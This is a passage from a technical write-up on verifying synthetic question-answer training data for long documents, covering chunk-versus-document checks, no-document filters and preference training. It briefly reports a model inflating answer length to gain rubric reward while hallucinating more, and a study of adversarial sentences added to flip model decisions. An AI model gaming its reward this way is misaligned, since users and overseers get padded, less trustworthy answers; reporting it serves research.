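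|D| + n|D| = (n + 1)|D|

tokens, leaving aside the prompts, questions and answers. With chunks of 8,000 tokens, n is 16 and the check reads 17 times as much as the round-trip check.

Token counts understate the difference for very long documents, because part of a model's computation grows with the square of the input length. Xiong and colleagues estimate that this part becomes a bottleneck at about 49,000 tokens for Llama 2 70B. *CRAwLeR* (2026), a study of legal search, criticises the pipeline in *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* for including the full document in two prompts for each query, which quickly becomes expensive with large collections of long documents.

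Wang and colleagues' documents contain between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens each, so running the full document once for each of their 178,000 pairs would mean processing between 6 and 23 billion tokens. They trained their model on 5 billion. For models of the same size, processing a token takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, but the check could still take as much computation as the training run.

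Comparing the answers is cheap by contrast. At the prices Feng and colleagues report, one judgement costs between about $0.00005 and $0.004, so two judgements for each of the 178,000 pairs would cost about $19 with the cheapest judge and $1,460 with the most expensive.

Developers can reduce the processing required by running the chunk first and sending only the pairs that pass to the full-document run, though this loses good pairs whose answers need the full document. They can also place the document before the question in the prompt and store the model's internal representation of it, so that the model processes the document once and reuses the result for every question. In the example with four chunks, this reduces the total from 640,000 tokens to about 256,000. *Squeezed Attention* speeds up work with such a stored document by loading only the parts that seem relevant to the question.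 This method needs testing for grounding checks because it might skip the note on page 41.

Asking several questions in one prompt also reduces the amount of text the model has to read, but the answers may affect each other. When Feng and colleagues gave a judge several facts to check at once, its agreement with human labels fell from 95.4% to 93.1%.

### The closest published methods

PreFixQA comes closest to the full check. GPT-4-Turbo wrote its short-answer questions from chunks of 47 scientific papers. Each question was answered five times from its chunk, and questions with inconsistent answers were dropped. GPT-4-Turbo then scored the remaining answers against the full paper, and a question was kept if at least three of its five answers scored above 8 out of 10.

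PreFixQA uses both the chunk and the full document, but in the second stage the model rates existing answers instead of writing its own. This could matter for the annual report, because a judge given "$216 million" can find that figure on page 12 and stop, while a model answering from scratch has no figure to look for. However, under the PreFixQA prompt, the judge must give a low rating when a question has several possible answers and the reply contains only one, which might catch "What was revenue?" PreFixQA is a test set, so it provides no evidence about how this kind of filtering affects a trained model.

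*How to Train Your Long-Context Visual Document Model* compares a training set with answers drawn from parts of documents to one with answers drawn from full documents. One pipeline extracts evidence from each page separately, ranks the pages and has a model answer from the most relevant ones or from the extracted evidence. The other has a model answer from the entire document. Training on 50,000 examples from the page-by-page pipeline led to a higher average on long-document tests than training on full-document examples (92.2 against 91.1), but a lower score on the corrected test set described above (54.5 against 57.0). Neither source of answers was clearly better, and the experiment doesn't show how often the two disagreed on the same question.

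Other methods vary the context differently. *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025) adds irrelevant documents and checks the answer again, and *Learning to Learn from Context* compares answers with and without the document. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) checks individual claims against chunks and then against the whole text.

In *LongPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) generate both answers but use them for training instead of filtering. A model writes an instruction from a chunk of up to 32,000 tokens, then responds to it twice, once with the chunk and once with the whole document. Chen and colleagues label the chunk response as preferred and the full-document response as rejected, then train the model to make the preferred response more likely, relative to the rejected one, when it sees the whole document. *SoLoPO* (2025) also uses short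 and long versions of a context in preference training.

*LongPO* assumes that a model built for short texts will answer better from a short text, and that the chunk contains everything the instruction needs. The results suggest that this is often true for small models. Mistral-7B gained 25 points on a set of tests with inputs of more than 100,000 tokens, and the method beat ordinary fine-tuning by more than 10 points. But if the instruction asked for Northern's revenue, the same labels would train the model to prefer $216 million over the restated $209 million. *LongPO* treats every disagreement between the two answers as a failure to read the long document, whereas a filter that always trusts the full-document answer treats it as a fault in the pair. Which makes fewer mistakes depends on how often the rest of a document changes the answer and how often the model misreads a long text.

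## Why the chunk and the full document give different answers

When the two runs disagree about Northern's revenue, the chunk answer is the one to drop, because page 41 corrects it. In other cases the full-document answer is wrong, or both answers are right and the question is flawed. The developer has to find the cause before deciding what to do with the pair.

Most disagreements have one of four causes. The question may be unclear without its chunk, another passage may override the chunk, the evidence may be spread over pages outside the chunk, or the model may have misread the long text. The first three causes can occur only when a passage that bears on the question lies outside the chunk. If all such passages are inside the chunk, a careful reader will give the same answer from either text, so a disagreement means that the model made a mistake.

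The developer needs to find E for most of the follow-up tests below. Having the model cite pages in both runs helps, but a model that missed page 41 won't cite it, so the developer should also search the document for the question's key terms.

### Questions that are unclear without their chunk

People who write questions beside a passage often forget that the reader may not have it. For *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017), Clark and Gardner labelled 500 random SQuAD questions by hand. They found that 67.4% made sense alone, and another 22.6% made sense once the reader knew which article they were about. For example, "What individual is the school named after?" is clear to a reader who knows the article is about Harvard University. The remaining 10%, such as "What was the first step in the reforms?", made sense only beside the paragraph.

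A model that reads the full document normally sees the title too, so the relevant figure for comparing chunk and document answers is 10%. The figure may be lower for synthetic questions if the generator's prompt forbids vague references, and higher for documents with many similar sections, such as annual reports.

Clark and Gardner also tested a question-answering model, which scored 80.2 F1 when given the right paragraph and 72.4 when it had to choose among 15 paragraphs from the article. The ambiguous questions alone could explain this drop of about eight points, though some of it probably came from the model picking the wrong paragraph for clear questions.

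Models often fail to write self-contained text even when the prompt asks for it. In *JointCQ*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen3-32B to extract self-contained factual claims from question-answer pairs. The same model then judged each claim in isolation. Only 61.8% counted as self-contained at first, while more than 90% met each of the other criteria, such as being supported by the source. The researchers regenerated the failures and filtered again until they had more than 3,000 usable samples. Their standard is stricter than a training question needs, because the judge saw only the claim, whereas a trained model sees the question with the full document.

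To test for ambiguity, the developer adds the missing detail to the question and runs it on the full document again. Suppose the chunk says that the Northern division opened two plants, page 20 of the annual report says that the Southern division opened three, and the question is "How many plants did the division open?" The chunk answer is two, but the full-document answer may be two, three or five. If the developer names the Northern division in the question and the full-document answer is then two, the ambiguous wording caused the difference.

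The added detail should identify the subject of the question, such as the division or the year. Naming the section or page is a cruder test, because it also makes the answers match when the chunk is out of date. If the question is about the revenue figure for Northern on page 12, the model will correctly answer $216 million from either text, and the developer may wrongly conclude that the original answers differed only because the question was vague.

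Sometimes the missing detail isn't in the chunk at all, as with the insurance statistics whose country names appeared only in section titles. Deng, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos (2024), in *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking*, search the whole document for it. Their method rewrites sentences for fact-checkers:

1. A program marks the names, pronouns, nouns and verbs in a sentence that a reader might not understand.
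2. A model writes a question about each one.
3. A keyword search finds relevant passages anywhere in the document, and another model answers the questions from them.
4. The questions and answers become plain statements, which a further model uses to rewrite the sentence.

In one example, "Bird is scrapping thousands of e-scooters" becomes a sentence about "California scooter sharing start-up Bird". The rewriting model leaves a sentence unchanged if it labels it as already clear or impossible to repair. The rewritten sentences improved the precision of evidence searches by only about one point on average. The same steps should work for training questions. For example, the model would find on page 12 that "What was revenue?" refers to the Northern division and add that to the question. Questions that the model can't repair should be removed from the training set.

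### Passages that override the chunk

An answer that is faithful to its chunk can still be wrong because of a correction, a contract amendment or a footnoted exception elsewhere in the document. Two extra runs show whether a particular passage is responsible. Suppose the chunk is page 12 of a report and the suspected passage is a note on page 41. The first run uses only those two pages, and the second uses the full report without page 41. If the model answers $209 million in the first run and $216 million in the second, the note caused the change, not the report's length.

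The note could still have misled the model. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) found in *JevOut* that added text can easily change a model's decision while the right answer stays the same. They tested four systems that choose among fixed options, including one called Jev, on questions each system had already answered correctly. For each question, they picked a wrong option and added background sentences to move the system towards it. In a question about climate ethics, Jev at first gave the right option a probability of 0.97. After one added sentence about effects on later generations, it chose the wrong option with a probability of 0.54.

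When a model wrote one neutral sentence per question without knowing which wrong option had been chosen, the sentence moved the systems to that option in 2.2 to 8.4% of cases. A program that could test up to 64 additions per question and build on the most promising succeeded in 61.4 to 73.2% of cases. Three annotators reviewed 250 of the successful additions and judged, by majority vote, that 91.6% read naturally, preserved the right answer and contained no decisive evidence for a different one.

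Ordinary documents don't contain sentences selected to mislead a particular model, so the neutral rates are closer to what would occur in a grounding check. But those rates were measured after adding one sentence, and a full document adds hundreds or thousands. They also don't count answers that changed to any other wrong option. Three of the four systems ran on models with fewer than two billion parameters, and larger models may change their answers less often.

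When page 41 changes the model's answer, the developer still has to check that the change is correct. A judge model or a person needs to read the passage and confirm that it concerns the same division, year and measure. For example, a note that restated Northern's revenue for the previous year might also change the model's answer, even though $216 million would still be correct.

### Evidence on several pages

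Counts and lists are especially risky because a chunk rarely shows that it is incomplete. In its prompts, NVIDIA gives the example of a document with 31 numbered items on pages 28 to 34, where a reader who stops at page 31 counts 16. A generator given a chunk that ends at page 31 would also write 16, even if it read every page in the chunk correctly.

To test whether the evidence is spread across the document, the developer shows the model each relevant passage separately and then all of them together. If the model gives the full-document answer only when it sees the passages together, the question can't be answered from the chunk alone. For counting questions, the model should list the items page by page, because lists are easier to compare than totals. A list from the chunk that is correct but incomplete will be a subset of the document's list.

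The full-document answer is the better target in these cases if the model found everything. NVIDIA's own model often did not, according to figures in the prompts of *Whole-Document QA* (2026). It answered 51% of questions correctly when the evidence was on one page, 23% when it was on four pages and 15% when it was on six or more. It typically found only a third to a half of the items it had to count, and it scored zero on 81% of questions that asked for a complete list. If a model also stops at page 31 in the full-document run, both runs return 16 and the check finds no disagreement.

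### Misreading the long text

A model can also get the answer wrong from the full document when the chunk contains all the evidence, because a longer text has more phrases that look like answers. Clark and Gardner give an example from a model trained only on paragraphs that contained the answer. Asked how many tree species are in the rainforest, it was more confident in 1,160,000, an area in square miles from a different paragraph, than in the correct answer, 1,100. The model also needed training on paragraphs that didn't contain the answer.

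To test for a misreading, the developer shows the model only the relevant passages, in their original order and with their headings. If the model gives the chunk answer again, the surrounding text probably caused the mistake and the pair is sound. Repeating the full-document run also helps, since misread answers should vary more between runs than clearly supported ones.

The result of this test depends on which passages the developer selects. If the developer shows the model only page 12, it will answer $216 million again, and the developer will mistake the correct full-document answer for a model error. The selection should include every passage the model cited in the full-document run, even those that look irrelevant.

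### Writing questions from page windows

NVIDIA's published prompts show how it tried to prevent these problems when generating about 11.4 million question-answer pairs from PDF documents for a model that reads page images. Some of the questions came from windows of consecutive pages.

To prevent ambiguity, the window prompt lists six kinds of anchor in order of preference:

1. a printed page number
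2. a numbered table or figure
3. the title of a table or chart
4. a named financial statement
5. a section heading
6. a description, such as a chart's axis label

If several nearby facts could answer a question, the question must include the detail that singles one out, such as the year or the subgroup. The reasoning that accompanies an answer must also use printed page numbers, because a model that sees the whole document can't tell which page is "the first page" of a chunk.

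The prompt also tells the generator to reject any question that needs a fact from outside the window. But the answering prompt allows abstention only on questions that NVIDIA intended to be unanswerable, and it favors a partial answer over a refusal. If the generator fails to reject an unsuitable question, the answering model can't flag it by abstaining.

The same model then scores each pair. It has to reject a question if someone reading the full 50-page document wouldn't know which table it refers to, but the model only has the window. If a question names page 12 and an appendix outside the window has its own page 12, the model can't detect the ambiguity.

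Questions with the answer "Not answerable" are even harder to check from a chunk, because that answer is correct only if no page of the document contains the information needed. An eight-page window from a 50-page document leaves 42 pages unread, and any of them could contain it.

The generator can instead narrow the question to something the window fully covers. "What was Northern's revenue in 2019?" is about the whole report, while "What does the table on page 12 give as Northern's revenue for 2019?" is about one table. If the window contains the whole table and the table has no column for 2019, the window is enough to show that the question has no answer. With the recipe's default settings, only about 1.6% of window questions are meant to be unanswerable.

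The whole-document prompt allows "Not answerable" only after the model has scanned every page. The full document is the right text to search, but a model that overlooks so much evidence can easily miss an answer, so a developer should confirm the result with a keyword search. For reinforcement learning, NVIDIA avoided the problem by replacing the images in existing questions with others that were unlikely to contain the answer. These examples, which made up 5 to 7% of the mixture, reduced invented answers to unanswerable questions and, to NVIDIA's surprise, also improved accuracy on answerable ones.

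### From windows to whole documents

Windows limit which questions the generator can write as well as what it can verify. A generator that sees only four pages can't write a question about how many appendices the document has. NVIDIA therefore began giving the generator every page of a document. The table shows how NVIDIA's development models scored in 2026 on MMLongBench-Doc, a public test of questions about long PDFs. NVIDIA added whole-document questions to the training data between the February and March columns.

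| Test questions | 9 February | 12 March | 25 March | 26 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 47.0 | 53.2 | 55.7 | 59.0 |
| Evidence on one page | 53.8 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 64.9 |
| Evidence on several pages | 25.6 | 43.9 | 47.2 | 48.4 |
| Unanswerable | 64.9 | 56.4 | 57.2 | 62.9 |

By 12 March, the score had risen by 18 points on questions with evidence on several pages and by 5 on questions with evidence on one. The generator's wider view may explain the larger gain, but NVIDIA made several other changes at around the same time. It replaced a 235-billion-parameter generator with a newer 397-billion-parameter one, aimed the prompts at the trained model's known weaknesses, and added about 432,000 pages of manuals and brochures.

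The style of the questions also changed. The whole-document prompt tells the generator to imitate the test's light references, such as "In this report", while the window prompt bans "the report" without an anchor. Part of the improvement could therefore come from training questions that looked more like the test questions. NVIDIA does not report a run in which only the amount of text the generator was given changed.

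The score on unanswerable questions fell by 8.5 points over the same period. NVIDIA had also cut the share of unanswerable questions in the training data and encouraged the model to attempt an answer, so whole-document generation may have had little to do with the drop.

The scores for 25 March include the effect of the judge filter, which removed about 10% of the pairs. NVIDIA chose a judge from a different model family because Qwen models had missed problems in pairs that Qwen models wrote. NVIDIA had also restructured the reasoning examples because its model sometimes stopped at the first relevant passage. It is therefore unclear how much of the 2.5-point gain came from the filter. Reinforcement learning then raised the overall score to 59.0. The released model, which NVIDIA trained on its final data mixture, scores 57.5.

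In NVIDIA's *Long-Document SDG*, this judge also scores pairs from page windows. Besides correctness, it scores each pair's value for training (30% of the total), the quality of the question (15%), its use of visual content (10%) and the answer's format (10%). Ambiguity therefore lowers a pair's score only slightly. A slightly ambiguous question can get 3 out of 5 for quality, and a vague reference such as "the table" can get 3 out of 5 for use of visual content. A pair with both flaws that is otherwise perfect still scores 0.90 out of 1.

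### Training a model to prefer the chunk answer

*LongPO* trains a model to prefer the chunk answer to the full-document answer, which is the right preference if E lies inside the chunk. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal extractor that would find everything in a document relevant to an instruction. Such an extractor is impractical, so they have the model write the instruction from the chunk instead. The chunk is then likely to contain an answer, but not necessarily all of E.

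Let y₁ be the chunk answer and y₂ the full-document answer. For one instruction q, the main part of the training loss is

−log σ( β log [p(y₁ | D, q) / p₀(y₁ | c, q)] − β log [p(y₂ | D, q) / p₀(y₂ | c, q)] ).

Here p is the model in training, p₀ is the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when p, given the full document, assigns a higher probability to the chunk answer and a lower one to the full-document answer.

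Mistral-7B's 25-point gain brought it to 39.3 on ∞Bench, the set of long-input tests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred answers reached 30.0. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method of preference training, reached 25.6 with the same preferred and rejected answers, so the labels alone don't explain the result. In DPO, the probabilities in the denominators come from the original model given the full document. Chen and colleagues give it the chunk instead, and they attribute most of the difference to this change, which also preserved the model's ability on short texts. Adding a loss term that trains the model on the document's own text also helped.

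The assumption was reasonable under these conditions, because Mistral-7B was built for inputs of 32,000 tokens and the documents had between 64,000 and 128,000, so many of its full-document answers were probably poor. The documents were books, scientific papers and code, which may contain fewer restated figures than financial reports do. However, a later chapter can still change the answer to a question about an earlier one.

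*SoLoPO* makes the same assumption but uses data built to satisfy it. The short text contains the documents that a question needs, about 1,100 tokens on average. The long text adds random unrelated documents, for a total of about 7,500. The model writes 32 answers from the short text, and a program uses a known reference answer to select a good one and a bad one. Training teaches the model to prefer the good answer y when it reads the short text. An extra penalty keeps the probability of y the same for both texts. In the version based on DPO, the penalty is proportional to

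| log p(y | short text, q) − log p(y | long text, q) |.

The penalty teaches the model to ignore the added documents, which is right if they are irrelevant but wrong if one of them contains a correction. In some tasks, such as translation, every sentence is relevant, so the short text and the long text are identical.

With this method, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 34.4 to 47.8 on the question-answering tests in LongBench, compared with 46.9 for ordinary DPO on answers to the long texts. The advantage was larger with SimPO, another form of preference training, which scored 48.4 with the method and 44.6 without it. On LongBench v2, which has longer documents, the DPO version scored 35.2 and the public *LongPO* model 33.3, although the *LongPO* model was trained on more data and longer documents. *SoLoPO* suggests that *LongPO* scored lower because it doesn't check that its preferred answer is better.

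When the two answers disagree, which one to trust depends partly on how often the model misreads the full document. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 pairs have faithful chunk answers, and the rest of the document changes the right answer in 30 of them, which the model always notices. If the model misreads the document in 200 other pairs, *LongPO*'s labels, which favor the chunk answer, are right in 200 of the 230 disagreements, or 87%. If a stronger model misreads only 10, the labels are right in 10 of 40 disagreements, and a filter that trusts the full-document answer is right in the other 30. A small model working far beyond its usual input length is probably closer to the 87% case.

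After running the follow-up tests, a developer can handle each pair according to why its answers differ. Cases where the model misread the document make good preference pairs for *LongPO*. Where another passage corrects or completes the chunk, the developer should reverse the labels so that the model learns to prefer $209 million. If the question is ambiguous, the developer needs to rewrite it before labeling either answer as preferred.

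## Answering without the document or with irrelevant text added

A model can answer a question about a document correctly without reading it. For example, if a passage says Boston played in the first modern World Series in 1903, a model that knows baseball history will answer "1903" whether it is given the chunk, the full document or no text. The chunk answer and the full-document answer then agree, but this doesn't show that the model used either text. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about standard test sets such as SQuAD, where a correct answer may come from the passage, memory or a good guess.

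The no-document answer, M(q), is the model's answer when it sees only the question. If M(q) matches the generated answer, the model didn't need the document.

### Removing the document

Researchers first used this test on model benchmarks. Kaushik and Lipton (2018), in *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, gave models only the question or only the passage from five reading comprehension benchmarks. On 14 of the 20 tasks in bAbI, a set of short artificial stories, models that never saw the question scored above 50%. SQuAD was harder to answer from partial input.

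Current models know far more than earlier ones, so they can answer more questions about real documents from memory. In *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual test on long documents, average accuracy fell from 0.73 with the document to 0.31 without it. Without the document, the model still gave the correct target date for reducing malaria, 2030, which is widely published. But when the question was how many obstacles a document listed, it answered "many" instead of "two".

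A wrong answer given without the document is harder to interpret than a right one. In *SpecRead* (2026), a test on hardware specifications, a small model answered 22 of 60 questions correctly with the text and 3 without it, all 3 on one type of question. Two other types asked the model to find a contradiction in the text or to compare the text with a circuit design, which nobody could do without the material. Failure on those questions is not evidence of what the model does or doesn't remember, and *SpecRead* draws no conclusion from it. Failure is equally uninformative on questions that are unclear outside their chunk, such as "What was revenue?"

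Whether the prompt lets a model abstain also affects which questions are removed. For *RECON* (2026), a test of how well AI agents remember long material, three models tried all 1,604 questions without the source and could abstain if unsure. The developers removed the 190 questions that more than one model answered correctly. Allowing abstention will miss facts that a model half remembers. Forcing an answer finds more of them but also removes good questions because of lucky guesses. With four answer options, a single guess would remove a quarter of questions by chance. Removing a question only when at least three of four independent guesses are right lowers that share to about 5%. A model's guesses aren't independent, since it may favor the same letter each time, so shuffling the options between runs would help.

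*RECON* also warns against using the same models to show that the remaining questions are clean. These models will score badly without the source because the developers kept the questions the models had mostly failed.

Selecting training examples requires a second condition, because a question that nobody can answer also passes the no-document test. *InfoMem* (2026) keeps a SQuAD example only if the model fails without the passage and succeeds with it.

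### Changing the names and numbers

Many long documents suitable for training are public, so the model that writes the answers may already have been trained on them. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, the AllSpark Team dealt with this by rewriting 3,515 documents before generating any questions. They used GLM-5.2 to replace proper names, change numbers, renumber sections and shuffle lists. An answer recalled from the original will then contain the old name or figure, which contradicts the rewritten document.

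The rewritten version then serves as the full document. An answer grounded in it can be false about the real company or standard, which is intended. But the rewriting has to be consistent. If a model changed group revenue in the invented annual report from $840 million to $190 million but left the Northern division's at $216 million, the division would earn more than the whole group. The team acknowledges that its rewriting is imperfect but doesn't report how often it introduced contradictions.

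Rewriting the documents seems to change how the answering model works. The team generated new questions and answers from 320 of the documents in their original form. The model's written reasoning had a median length of 2,600 tokens for these, compared with 4,000 for rewritten documents. The shorter reasoning is consistent with the model recalling the documents instead of reading them, although the two sets of questions were different.

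A drop in accuracy after renaming does not by itself prove that a model was recalling answers. *MemoReason* (2026) found that models did worse on documents with invented names than on the originals. If they had been relying on memory, their wrong answers should often have been the real-world ones, but they rarely were. Unfamiliar names seem to make reasoning harder more generally. Asking questions about the original text without showing the document gives better evidence of memory, because the model has nothing to misread.

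Developers can also invent the source material. Some tasks in CL-bench, the test the AllSpark Team used to measure its results, are based on invented sources such as the laws of fictional countries. According to *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), experts spent about 20 hours on each context, and GPT-5.1 solves fewer than 1% of CL-bench tasks without the context. *LongZero* (2026) automates the invention by having a model write a short specification of a fictional world, which fixes the answers, and then expand it into long documents. A program keeps a question only if its answer, or an equivalent name, appears word for word in the finished text. This check catches facts lost during the expansion, but it wouldn't catch a second passage that contradicts the answer. The AllSpark Team tried documents written entirely by models, found them too simple and too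 similar to be of much use, and rewrote real documents instead.

### The gap check

After rewriting, the team compared answers given with and without the document:

1. GLM-5.2 writes up to three questions about the rewritten document. Each comes with a rubric, a list of at least seven points that a good answer should meet. At least five points must refer to specific values in the document.
2. A second model, the teacher, answers the question with the document. This answer, including the reasoning, will be the training target.
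3. The teacher answers again without the document and with an instruction to do its best from memory.
4. A judge model scores both answers against the rubric. The share of points met is p₊ with the document and p₋ without it.
5. The team keeps the example only if p₊ ≥ 0.60, p₋ ≤ 0.30 and p₊ − p₋ ≥ 0.40.

The last condition matters only when p₊ is below 0.70, because above that the first two conditions already guarantee a gap of at least 0.40. For example, if p₊ is 0.60, p₋ can be at most 0.20.

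The limit on p₋ isn't zero because an answer can meet some points without any knowledge of the document. Suppose the question about the annual report is "By how much did the company restate the Northern division's revenue?", and the instructions require one sentence with page references. The rubric might have seven points:

- the original figure, $216 million
- the restated figure, $209 million
- the difference, $7 million
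- a reference to page 12
- a reference to page 41
- a single sentence
- no invented reason for the change

With the report, the teacher's answer meets every point except the reference to page 12, so p₊ = 6/7, or 0.86. Without it, the teacher writes one sentence saying it doesn't know. This answer still meets the last two points, so p₋ = 2/7, or 0.29. The gap is 0.57 and the example passes. If the teacher had guessed one more point correctly, p₋ would have been 0.43 and the example would have failed.

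The team's example of a failing case is a question about the original text of RFC 6979, a 2013 public standard for digital signatures. The question asked for details from the title page, such as the author and date. Without the document, the teacher met 100% of the rubric's content points, so p₋ was 1.00 and no score with the document could produce a gap of 0.40. With the document, the teacher drafted the answer from memory before writing a line about checking the first page, and its whole reasoning took 584 tokens. On a question about a rewritten network protocol, the teacher scored 17% without the document. With the document, its reasoning ran to 2,905 tokens and cited sections of the text 39 times. The two cases involve different standards and questions, so they illustrate the effect of rewriting but don't measure it.

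### How much the filter contributed

On the first attempt, 32.5% of the examples failed the gap check. For each failure, the team gave the generator the reason for the rejection, had it write a new question and rubric for the same document, and ran the check again. They discarded the example if the second question also failed. At three questions per document, there were at most 10,545 initial questions, and the finished set has 9,625 examples. These counts imply that the second question passed for at least 70% of the initial failures.

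To measure the effect of the gap check, the team trained the same model on two sets of 3,000 examples, with GLM-5.2 as the teacher. One set had passed the check, and the other was a random sample of the examples as they stood before the check.

| Training data | CL-bench score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 13.7% |
| 3,000 examples without the gap check | 17.75% |
| 3,000 examples that passed the gap check | 19.17% |

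The check added 1.42 points, or about 27 more tasks solved out of 1,899. The team reports one score for each set, so chance could account for much of the difference. Even if the whole difference is real, the check explains about a quarter of the improvement over the original model, and the unfiltered examples account for the rest.

It is also unclear which part of the check helped. The team concludes that examples that don't need the document hurt training. But an example can also fail because p₊ is below 0.60, which means the teacher answered badly even with the document. Removing bad answers could raise the score by itself. The team doesn't report how many examples failed each condition, and it didn't train on a set filtered by p₊ alone, which would show how much of the improvement came from removing bad answers.

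The complete pipeline scored much higher than any of these runs. With all 9,625 examples and a stronger teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T, the model reached 22.8%, and reinforcement learning raised that to 24.6%. The total gain of nearly 11 points is the combined effect of the rewriting, the questions, the teacher, the amount of data and the extra training. Changing only the teacher moved the score by up to 3.1 points on identical questions, about twice as much as the gap check did.

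### Adding irrelevant documents

Alibaba's researchers combined the no-document test with a test in the opposite direction for *QwenLong-L1.5*, a model for reasoning over long texts. They generated questions in several ways. For general questions, they used three roles:

1. A proposer reads a group of documents and writes a question and an answer. It also sees earlier questions about the same documents, so that it writes harder and more varied ones.
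2. A solver answers the question from the documents.
3. A verifier decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. If they do, the pair goes into the dataset and onto the list that the proposer sees next.

This is a round-trip check whose source is a group of documents instead of one passage. For other questions, they built the answer from structured data, for example by running a database query over tables from financial reports.

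The researchers then ran two more checks on all the examples. First, they had a model answer each question without the source and dropped the questions it got right. Second, they added irrelevant documents to the source, had the model answer several times, and dropped a question only if every attempt was wrong.

The second rule is lenient. A model with a 10% chance of answering correctly on each attempt has a 57% chance of at least one correct answer in eight attempts. This leniency makes sense for reinforcement learning, since a hard question that the model sometimes gets right is useful practice. But it makes the rule a weak grounding check, because a wrong generated answer survives if the model repeats it once.

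The choice of added text further limits this check. Adding irrelevant documents tests whether the model can still find the evidence among other text, but those documents can't supply a correction that the generator missed, because ten other companies' reports won't contain the note on page 41.

The two checks, together with filters for difficulty, duplicates and overlap with test questions, reduced the dataset from 42,700 examples to 14,100. The researchers don't say how many examples each check removed, and they didn't train a model without the two checks. The finished model scored an average of 9.9 points higher than its starting point across six long-context tests. In their experiments, the researchers traced parts of that gain to new training methods, but none of it to the checks specifically.

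*SPELL* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier system from the same laboratory, does isolate the effect of the no-document filter. One model plays all three roles and learns from the results. The questioner starts with five documents from a larger group, and the responder receives the whole group, including documents the questioner never saw. If the model can answer a question without any documents, the system penalizes the questioner and discards the question. The table shows the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without this filter.

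| Test | With the filter | Without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Questions that combine several documents | 63.1 | 60.1 |
| LongBench v2 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| Frames (questions on Wikipedia topics) | 46.7 | 46.4 |
| DocMath (calculations from financial reports) | 45.8 | 47.0 |
| Average | 47.2 | 46.2 |

The average gain of one point is about as small as the AllSpark Team's. Performance fell on the financial questions. This may be because few models have memorized the figures from company accounts that the calculations need, so the filter has little to remove. Yang and colleagues don't test this explanation.

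A no-document test is poorly suited to catching hallucinated questions, which is the purpose they give for the filter. Suppose the generator produces a question based on an invented detail, such as where Northern built its plants, with "Ohio" as the answer. A model without the report is unlikely to answer "Ohio", so the question passes as one that needs the document. The responder has to catch it later by failing to find Ohio in the text.

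### Needing a document and being supported by it

Whether a model needs a document to produce an answer is separate from whether the document supports that answer. A model asked about the annual report can give an answer the report supports without seeing the report. It can also give an unsupported answer that it could not have produced without the report.

| Question | Generated answer | Needs the report | Report supports it |
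|---|---|---|---|
| How many plants did the Northern division open? | Two | Yes | Yes |
| What was the Northern division's revenue for the year? | $216 million | Yes | No, page 41 restates it |
| Which country's food-labelling rules does the division follow? | The US | No, a model can guess | Yes |
| What must US labels on packaged food declare? | Major allergens | No | No |

A filter whose only test is to remove the document keeps the first two pairs and drops the last two. It is right about the plants and the allergens, but it keeps the outdated revenue figure and drops the correct answer about labelling rules.

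Only the run with the document can show whether the document supports the answer, and that run has to use the whole report. With page 12 alone, the results are the same as for a good example, because the model fails without the page and gives $216 million with it.

The gap check uses the whole rewritten document, but it can still let unsupported statements through. An answer can fail up to 40% of its rubric and remain a training target, and the team doesn't correct it first. In the restatement example, the teacher could cite both pages correctly and then add that an accounting error at one of the new plants caused the change. It would lose the point for inventing a reason and still score 6/7. A false statement about something the rubric doesn't cover wouldn't lower the score.

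The team saw a related problem in reinforcement learning, where the reward was the share of rubric points met. The median answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and the model failed more often on points about avoiding hallucination. A longer answer is likely to meet more points, but it also has more room for unsupported claims.

### Facts that the model already knows

One objection to a no-document filter, suggested by the pair about labelling rules, is that it discards true, well-supported answers just because the model already knows them. This matters little for a test set, since the aim is to measure reading and more questions are usually available. But removing these answers from training data changes what the model learns about when to trust a document.

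If a no-document filter leaves only examples that require the document, the model may come to rely too heavily on supplied text. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* reports this problem and measures it by asking a model factual questions twice, once alone and once with related documents that didn't contain the answer. The documents lowered its scores by 30 to 40%. Training on questions with irrelevant context reduced the drop to 10%. When the supplied text lacks the answer, the model has to use what it already knows. The filter would discard the examples that the model can answer this way, so a developer building a search product should keep some of them.

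The objection has less force when the goal is to make a model follow a contract or a manual that may differ from what it learned in training, because the model should then look in the document first. The training also seems to reduce general knowledge only slightly. After fine-tuning on the AllSpark Team's examples, the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell from 20.9 to 18.7, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 20.4.

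Other researchers do the opposite and keep only what the model already knows. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split training answers into claims and wrote five questions about each one. They removed a claim if the model couldn't recall it consistently before fine-tuning. In biographies written by the resulting 4-billion-parameter model, 56.2% of claims were supported, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model also refused 252 of 500 requests instead of 4, so the total number of supported claims fell by about half.

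The two approaches are compatible because Becker and colleagues exempt any claim already in the prompt. When the prompt includes a document with the question, the model can read an unfamiliar fact there. The models that lost known facts in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had no such document.

A no-document filter is therefore risky if the evidence later goes missing from the training context, as may have happened when Xiong and colleagues shortened their documents. The model would know some of the missing answers in unfiltered data but almost none in filtered data, and the damaged examples would be the kind that does most harm. Rewritten names could make this worse. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, learning facts about invented places with realistic names made the model forget facts about real places, while learning facts about random strings of characters did almost no damage,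 even with a million of them. A developer who shortens documents should check before training that the evidence is still there.

The filter's results also depend on which model answers without the document. The AllSpark Team tested the teacher because it wanted reasoning that relied on the text. But the teacher, Qwen3.8-2.4T, scores 49.6 on SimpleQA and the model in training scores 20.9, so the teacher can answer many questions without the document that the smaller model can't. If the training target is only a short answer, the developer can run the no-document test on the model in training instead, which keeps supported facts that this model hasn't yet learned.

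## Asking the same questions of a summary and its source

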